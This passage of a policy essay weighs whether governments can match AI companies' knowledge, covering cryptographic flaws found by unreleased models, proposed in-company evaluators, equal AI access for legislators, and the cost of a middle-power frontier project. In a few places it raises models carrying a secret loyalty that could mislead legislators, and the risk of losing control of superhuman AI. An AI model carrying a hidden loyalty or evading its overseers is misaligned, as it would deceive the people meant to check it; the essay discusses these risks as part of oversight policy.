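| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

Davidson doubts that monthly doubling would come soon after AI matches human abilities, though he thinks it more plausible after a burst of AI self-improvement. He also expects the government to have strong reasons to intervene, because industry on that scale could produce weapons. A company would have one advantage over a country, because it is better coordinated and could more easily turn down sales that would help others copy its technology.

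A government would not need advanced AI to notice a company's factories doubling every month, since they would use a great deal of land and electricity. But it could easily miss the earlier stage, when the company was automating its research on computers it already had, and that is when the government could most easily stop it. A company could also become too powerful for its own government without owning half the world's capital, for instance if the tax office and the army could not work without its AI.

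### Who knew first about the flaws in cryptography

Governments used to be ahead in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, and kept their work secret until 1997.

In 2026 private companies seem to have been first. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography during tests of models it had not yet released. The flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the US government wants everyone to adopt. The companies wrote that they had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

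Anthropic had handled a smaller discovery differently in July. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding threatened any system in use, and the company described both publicly.

Officials struggled to explain the December discoveries. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed them and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a statement of its own, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world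 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days later officials coordinated their statements with Anthropic and OpenAI to calm people down.

The NSA may have already known about the flaws and kept quiet. But it urged an immediate move to the new standards only after the companies came forward, which suggests that it hadn't known about all the flaws.

The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about parity. As far as outsiders know, the government had no model of its own that could find these flaws, yet it learned of them before the public did. Its mathematicians could also check what the companies told them, because testing an attack on a cipher is much easier than inventing one, but they could not check whether the companies had told them everything. The companies are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long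 the companies knew of the flaws before the government did.

Public testing institutes would have had trouble finding the flaws themselves. The UK AI Security Institute can measure how well a model breaks into a network because its staff know what a successful break-in looks like, but nobody could have written a test with the answer to an unknown mathematical problem. An institute would need the unreleased model, plenty of compute and expert mathematicians to discover such an ability. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, argues more generally that governments cannot be confident they know what unreleased models can do unless companies have a duty to disclose it.

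Knowledge of this kind also gives a government power over its citizens. Until everyone has changed to the new standards, someone who knows about a flaw may be able to read private messages or forge signatures. The NSA once kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for years and used it for spying, until someone stole the attack code and published it in 2017. There is no evidence that the NSA is exploiting the new discoveries, but a government that learns about flaws early has to decide whether to repair them or use them.

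### What the state can do without frontier AI

The American government has overruled its AI companies several times in 2026 without having a better model than theirs. Its export order in June made Anthropic switch off two models at once, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government can also pass laws, cancel contracts and, as a last resort, send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. A company could resist that only if its AI gave it some form of force, or if the government could not manage without the company.

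However, a government that doesn't understand the technology can misuse these powers. The June order may be an example, since weaker models turned out to find the same software flaws. With better testing, officials might have issued a narrower order or none at all.

Controls on release also leave a company free to use a model internally. The models that found the cryptographic flaws were still unreleased, and a company automating its own research would not need to release anything.

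For now, the US government relies mostly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

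Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and the plan sets dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors would know more than officials do today, but an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. What the government learns will also depend on how much of the findings it sees.

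### Five ways to close the gap

Each of the main remedies would tell the government more about AI. Some would also give it new power over the public.

| Remedy | What the government learns | What power it gains over citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute with early access | What a nearly finished model can do | Little, if the institute only tests |
| Government evaluators inside companies | What unreleased models can do and how fast they are improving | A veto over AI that officials could abuse |
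| Public compute | Whatever its researchers can find by running models at length | Depends on who may use the chips |
| Equity stakes | Finances and major plans | Influence over the AI, and income that does not come from taxpayers |
| Single national project | Almost everything, though perhaps only a few officials know it | The most capable AI, with no outside supplier to refuse |

A testing institute is the mildest remedy, and its usefulness depends on its staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released six models a year, and a thorough test took one team six weeks, CAISI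 would need at least four full teams, and more if several models arrived together.

The strongest proposal for evaluators inside companies is the SAFE AI Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others.

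Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This answer to the parity problem is unusual because the government could slow the companies to a pace it could follow instead of speeding up to match them.

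The draft's timetable would undo some of this. The secretary's power to issue emergency orders to stop a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work.

Evaluators could make it much harder for a company to hide a dangerous ability or a secret loyalty in its AI, and their job would not involve using the AI on the public. The secretary's veto is more worrying. A president who wanted a model to favour the government, or to help with surveillance, could hint that approval depended on it. The sponsors promise due process in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). To prevent such pressure, the law would need to state the permitted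 reasons for blocking a model, and courts would have to hear appeals quickly.

Public compute would let government researchers run a model for weeks on chips that its developer could not monitor or switch off. They would still need the developer to hand over the parameters, or else have to use open-weight models that are a few months behind. Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic's commitments for the next decade average about $52 billion a year, almost 16 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in 2025. But a testing programme needs far less compute than a frontier developer. If universities and public defenders could use the same chips, the government would gain little extra power.

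A government that takes a stake in an AI company may earn money without learning much about the company. When the United States took about a tenth of Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A government could instead ask an AI company for a special share that carries the right to inspect its models. But a government that profits from a company will be reluctant to stop it, and if its income from AI is large enough, it could depend less on its taxpayers.

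A national project would put the government's own staff in charge of building the AI, but most of the government might know very little about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into military spending, stopped asking about an enormous secret plant when the secretary of war asked him to. The plant was being built to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he had become president. A secret AI project could likewise help the executive catch up with the companies but leave everyone meant to supervise the executive uninformed.

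### Equal access for legislatures, courts and auditors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest preventing this second gap by sharing the most capable AI with legislators and auditors. Suppose a president's staff use AI to draft a 3,000-page emergency bill containing a clause that lets the president replace election officials. Legislators with much weaker AI might miss the clause or learn too late how it interacts with existing law. With equally good AI, they could find it the same afternoon and draft an amendment.

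Equal access would have to mean more than a subscription to the same model:

- Legislators and auditors would need new versions as early as the executive gets them.
- They would need enough compute. With a hundredth of the executive's chips, they could check only about a hundredth as many documents.
- Neither the executive nor the supplier should be able to read their questions or cut them off.
- They would need technical staff of their own to tell when the AI was wrong.

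Congress has done something similar before. It relied heavily on the president's budget office for figures until 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office during a dispute with Richard Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved. It also created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but stopped funding it in 1995. A new office of that kind could test models for Congress, and the evaluators in the SAFE draft could send their reports to it and the commerce secretary at the same time.

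Courts would use their access differently, since they act only when somebody brings a case. A judge might have to decide whether a company had secretly built a loyalty into a model, or whether an official's AI had singled out political opponents for prosecution. Each side would have its own experts and perhaps its own AI. The court could appoint a neutral expert with full access to the model and its records, so that the judge would not have to rely on whichever side had the better technology.

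The main argument against equal access is security. Every additional user could leak a model's secrets or misuse its most dangerous abilities, and Congress has 535 members and thousands of staff. The risk is smaller if access depends on the task. All legislators could use the best AI for law, budgets and strategy, while a small office with security clearance tested its ability to hack and design weapons. Legislators should also use models from more than one developer, because a single model with a hidden loyalty to the president could mislead them while helping him.

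Even if legislators and judges had the same AI as the president, the president would still command the army and the federal police. But they could discover an abuse earlier, while the president still needed people who might refuse to carry it out.

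## Whether a trailing state could catch up, and at what cost

The US government can order its AI companies to share what they know. A country without a frontier developer would have to create one. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates what that might cost a coalition of middle powers.

### What $500 billion would buy

He arrives at roughly $500 billion over four years, and admits that some of his numbers "might be off by a lot".

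| Item | Cost in billions of dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political support | 80 | Energy subsidies, dividends and payments to regions that host data centres |
| Staff | 65 | Founders, senior researchers and about 3,000 engineers |
| Existing companies | 25 | About half of the middle powers' AI sector |
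| Temporary compute | 25 | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new data centres open |
| Electricity | 13 | Power, grid improvements and new generating capacity |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia's AI chips. Leicht starts from the compute that one major American developer had scheduled when he wrote in June 2026. His figure comes to between $92,000 and $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. He expects the project to pay more than Amazon or Google would, because it would have little experience building data centres and would be buying in a crowded market.

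Leicht disputes the hope that a state could catch up far more cheaply, which some people base on reports that Chinese companies trained famous models for a few million dollars. Leicht says those figures cover only the final training run and leave out the earlier experiments, the later training and the AI agents that now do much of a developer's research.

Some of his smaller figures don't quite add up. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he would pay them, they would cost between $3 billion and $5 billion over four years. His $3 billion for power would run 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for only about one year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Neither changes the total much. More seriously, he gives no separate figure for protecting the project against spies, and a thief who copied the finished model would avoid the cost of developing it.

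The largest item can be roughly checked against Anthropic's stock market filings. The company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030, a little over four years from now. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If that split continued, Anthropic would spend at least $300 billion on research and training by the end of 2030. Leicht's project, which would have few customers to serve, would spend between $313 billion and $338 billion on compute and electricity. That is roughly enough to match one company's present plans, but it leaves little room for those plans to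 grow.

Anthropic can also spread its costs by leasing, which the coalition could not easily copy. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies finance the buildings because they trust Anthropic to pay the rent. A project without revenue would need governments to guarantee its rent, so taxpayers would bear the risk whether it rented or bought.

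The coalition could afford the project, which at $125 billion a year would take about half a percent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts peak American spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of national output and on the Apollo programme at 0.8 percent. In return for their money, the governments would own the developer, much as European states backed Airbus, and could later sell shares in it.

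Money alone might not be enough to catch up, however. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both spent heavily and still fell behind, and Leicht notes that xAI now rents its compute to Anthropic.

### Why the price rises

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that taking six months to approve the budget would add at least $100 billion to the cost. By the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, he said, they would need about $1 trillion. He gave the original figure in June, so by his estimate the cost has already reached about $600 billion.

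Leicht expects the project's price to rise by at least $200 billion a year, and idle buildings would account for only a small part of that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a year's delay to 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $28 billion. Leicht attributes the rise to scarcer chips, to American developers pulling further ahead and guarding their coding agents more closely, and to growing awareness in Washington of what the project could achieve.

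The leading models would also keep improving while the coalition built its own. Leicht thinks the coalition could produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of opening its first data centres. If all went well, it could release a frontier model about two years after launch. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models' time horizon would have grown about a hundredfold by then.

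Leicht thinks reaching the frontier once would help for only about three months. American developers pay for each new model partly with income from the last one. The coalition would also have to build a software business, which Europe has often found harder than building infrastructure. Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the project, and perhaps to push domestic companies to use its models even when American ones are available.

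### Staff, chips and loyal members

The project would have to hire most of its engineers from frontier developers, because those engineers know methods that their employers have never published. Leicht calls hiring them a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. About seven founders would each need guaranteed pay in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The project would also spend at least $10 billion compensating recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving. Hiring is becoming a less useful way to get this knowledge as companies restrict what each employee can see and give more of the research to AI.

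The new staff would want AI agents too. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones, and other companies could do the same. Leicht hopes that an American company would sell the coalition access anyway, perhaps because it didn't take the project seriously. Otherwise the coalition would fall back on Chinese open-weight models, which have improved since he wrote. By one general index, the best trailed the frontier by about three months in December.

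Chips are the coalition's biggest vulnerability, because Washington could stop Nvidia from selling them. Nvidia would like more customers and has influence with the Trump administration, so it might lobby against a ban. If that failed, the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and other supplies. It would then have little left to offer in exchange for access to American models, so if the project failed, its members could be worse off than if they had never started.

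Leicht wants the project to be run like a private company, with a small group of founders in charge and offices in several countries. Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician or official who believed in the project and handled all of that government's contact with it. Other countries could buy guaranteed access on slightly worse terms, but they wouldn't get a vote.

The United States would try to tempt members away, for instance by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. If each of six governments had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all six would stay for four years would be only 29 percent. The coalition therefore has to be able to survive a departure, and Leicht would make members that left early forfeit their shares. guywj would first test whether the same governments can stay united in a much cheaper campaign for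 access.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents for a shared frontier project. Both show that European governments can jointly fund a difficult project for decades. But Airbus had years to catch up with Boeing, and a shared AI project would have less time if the leader's systems became ten times as capable every year.

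### What governments have built so far

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding and says work should begin in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

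The compute figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year is less certain because it comes from a summary written by AI, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year, or 0.4 percent of the 3 million that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The initial funding would cover about six days of Anthropic's obligations for the next 12 months.

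Le Fil IA describes EFAI as a non-profit, open laboratory that will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Its founders are not trying to match American spending. To reach the frontier with 0.4 percent of the compute, its researchers would need a method about 260 times as efficient as today's. They would also have to stop richer developers from adopting it, which is hard for a laboratory that publishes its work. Leicht considers such research a reasonable small bet but a poor substitute for a frontier project. EFAI could still be worth its modest cost if it trained researchers or produced better AI for European robots.

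The European Union's plan for seven large data centres, or "gigafactories", is much bigger. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was firm in July and that the chips will be American. McNeil gives at least 100,000 chips per site, but E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* describes four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones with 40,000 to 100,000 each, for a total of 220,000 to 600,000. Even 600,000 chips would be only a fifth of Leicht's requirement, and many companies would share them.

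France's Mistral is Europe's closest equivalent to a frontier developer. It runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but McNeil reports that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. Leicht proposes buying companies like Mistral for their staff and data and building a new organisation, because he thinks the best researchers see the existing companies as failed competitors. Mistral has turned towards industry. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that on 2 December it joined Airbus, BMW and five other European groups in promising to speed up AI development through projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes Macron as saying at the end of the conference that he was convinced Europeans "can win this race".

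Chatham House surveyed national AI programmes up to late 2025 and found that only the United States and China want to dominate the frontier.

| Country | Programme | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $75 billion announced in June 2025 | Control every part of an AI system without relying on foreigners |
| United Arab Emirates | $200 billion for AI infrastructure, including a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI | Gain investment and influence by hosting American AI |
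| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned company | Build Arabic models and rely less on American and Chinese AI |
| Britain | Public, private and foreign compute | Support defence and other sensitive work |
| Japan | Partnerships with Nvidia | Raise productivity as the workforce shrinks |
| India | AI for health, farming and the country's many languages | Improve public services |

South Korea comes closest to acting on premise 6. Its $75 billion is 15 percent of Leicht's budget, although it covers much more than a frontier model. The Emirati site would draw nearly a fifth of the power Leicht's project needs, but an American company would run the models there. Chatham House considers fully home-grown AI unrealistic for Britain.

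No middle power has yet begun a project on the scale that premise 6 would require. That is weak evidence against the premise, since governments may be slow to understand the danger. Leicht thinks political awareness will always lag at least a few months behind what is needed. He would support the project if governments became willing to pay for it and the United States either blocked the access deals he prefers or stopped sending chips to its allies' data centres.

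### Whether a frontier model would make its owner safer

A country could spend the $500 billion and still have a model some months behind the best. Leicht thinks such a model would be nearly worthless for security. If the United States denies other countries access to the best AI, a second-best model won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, buying American AI is cheaper.

This overlooks what might happen in between. The export order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and a slightly older model would have been good enough for most users. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that middle powers pool money and talent in an open model "one or two steps behind the frontier", to keep the market competitive and hold down the price of American AI. Leicht accepts that followers weaken American leverage a little, but would encourage them through ordinary economic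 policy.

The 80,000 Hours interview describes two ways to follow the leading AI developer. A developer that does all its own research but stays four months behind would cost almost as much as a frontier developer. One that copies the leader is much cheaper, but it can copy only what the leader releases. The copying developer would therefore struggle most during a long cut-off, when its country needed it most.

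The attempt might also provoke the United States to retaliate, as Leicht expects. Even an open model four months behind would anger American officials, because anyone in the world could use a dangerous new ability that soon after American developers found it. If the project got close to superhuman AI, China or Russia might try to sabotage it too.

Supporters can reply that Washington might dismiss the project as another European failure until its data centres were running, when it would be too late to block the chip shipments. But the coalition would have to persuade parliaments and some of the world's best researchers that it would succeed, and American officials would hear the same case. Supporters could also say that a country already facing coercion has less to lose by provoking more, but that is a better argument for waiting until relations have broken down than for starting now.

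Another frontier developer would also add to the risk that somebody loses control of superhuman AI. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two developers and 14 percent with three. If competition made all three hurry and raised each one's risk to 7 percent, the total would be about 20 percent. A coalition that started late would be under particular pressure to skimp on safety, and if it got close to the leaders, they could become less willing to spend time on safety too.

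Leicht points out that his project would face less commercial pressure than American companies do, because it would not have to win consumers or impress investors. A coalition would also be safer than six national projects, and it could offer to hold back its own research in exchange for American and Chinese restraint. It would have to make that offer before its members had committed $500 billion to reaching the frontier, because after that voters would see a pause as a waste.

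Success would also concentrate power at home. Sharing control among several democracies should help, but Leicht wants the founders to have as much freedom as possible, and they would deal only with officials chosen for believing in the project. If governments then steered companies towards the project's models, many critics and opposition parties might depend on the same AI as the ministers they were trying to hold to account. Supporters can fairly answer that Europeans have even less control over an American developer. The coalition could also appoint independent auditors who report to parliaments, and it could let people keep using foreign models, though it would lose customers that way.

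### How close is close enough

How good a country's own AI must be depends on what the country wants it for. The lags below are rough judgements. The last column is calculated from METR's doubling time, assuming that the leader's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Purpose | Longest useful lag | Time horizon of the country's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off | About 12 months | Under 3 hours |
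| Do most ordinary work at home and hold down the price of imported AI | About 6 months | About 9 hours |
| Defend networks against an attacker with the best AI | 3 months or less | At least 15 hours |
| Keep up with the leader during an intelligence explosion | Almost none | About 27 hours |

A trailing state could rely on its own AI more easily for domestic work than for competing abroad. A six-month-old model can still write reports, check invoices and answer customers. But an exporter competing with American companies to design a new drug or machine might lose if its AI were even slightly worse. According to Brookings, middle powers have their best chance in AI for factories and robots, where they already have strong manufacturers and useful data. A country could lead in those fields without a frontier language model.

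For defence, the leading state's unreleased models matter more than the ones it sells, so the real gap may be wider than the gap between public models. Having its own model would help a trailing state find and repair security flaws, but early access to an ally's newest model might protect it better, unless the ally was the attacker. Against invasion or nuclear threats, a second-strike capability would protect a state more than matching the leader's AI, though few middle powers have one.

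The value of a national model in bargaining depends on how much harm it would prevent if the supplier cut the country off. Suppose losing American AI would cost a country $100 billion a year, and a model six months behind the frontier would reduce the loss to $40 billion, giving the country much less reason to give in to a threat. A model three months behind might reduce the loss to $25 billion, but it would be worth building only if it cost less than $15 billion a year more than the six-month model. Full parity would remove the loss, but Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, which is more than the country would lose from the cut-off. The project could make sense if several countries with losses on this scale shared it and thought a long cut-off was likely.

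Leicht recommends keeping a weaker domestic model in reserve, but how far behind it can safely fall depends on the pace of progress. If the doubling time for AI time horizons fell from 3.6 months to two, the leader's time horizon would be eight times that of a model six months behind, up from about three times. The reserve model might then no longer be good enough for ordinary work, even if it had been before.
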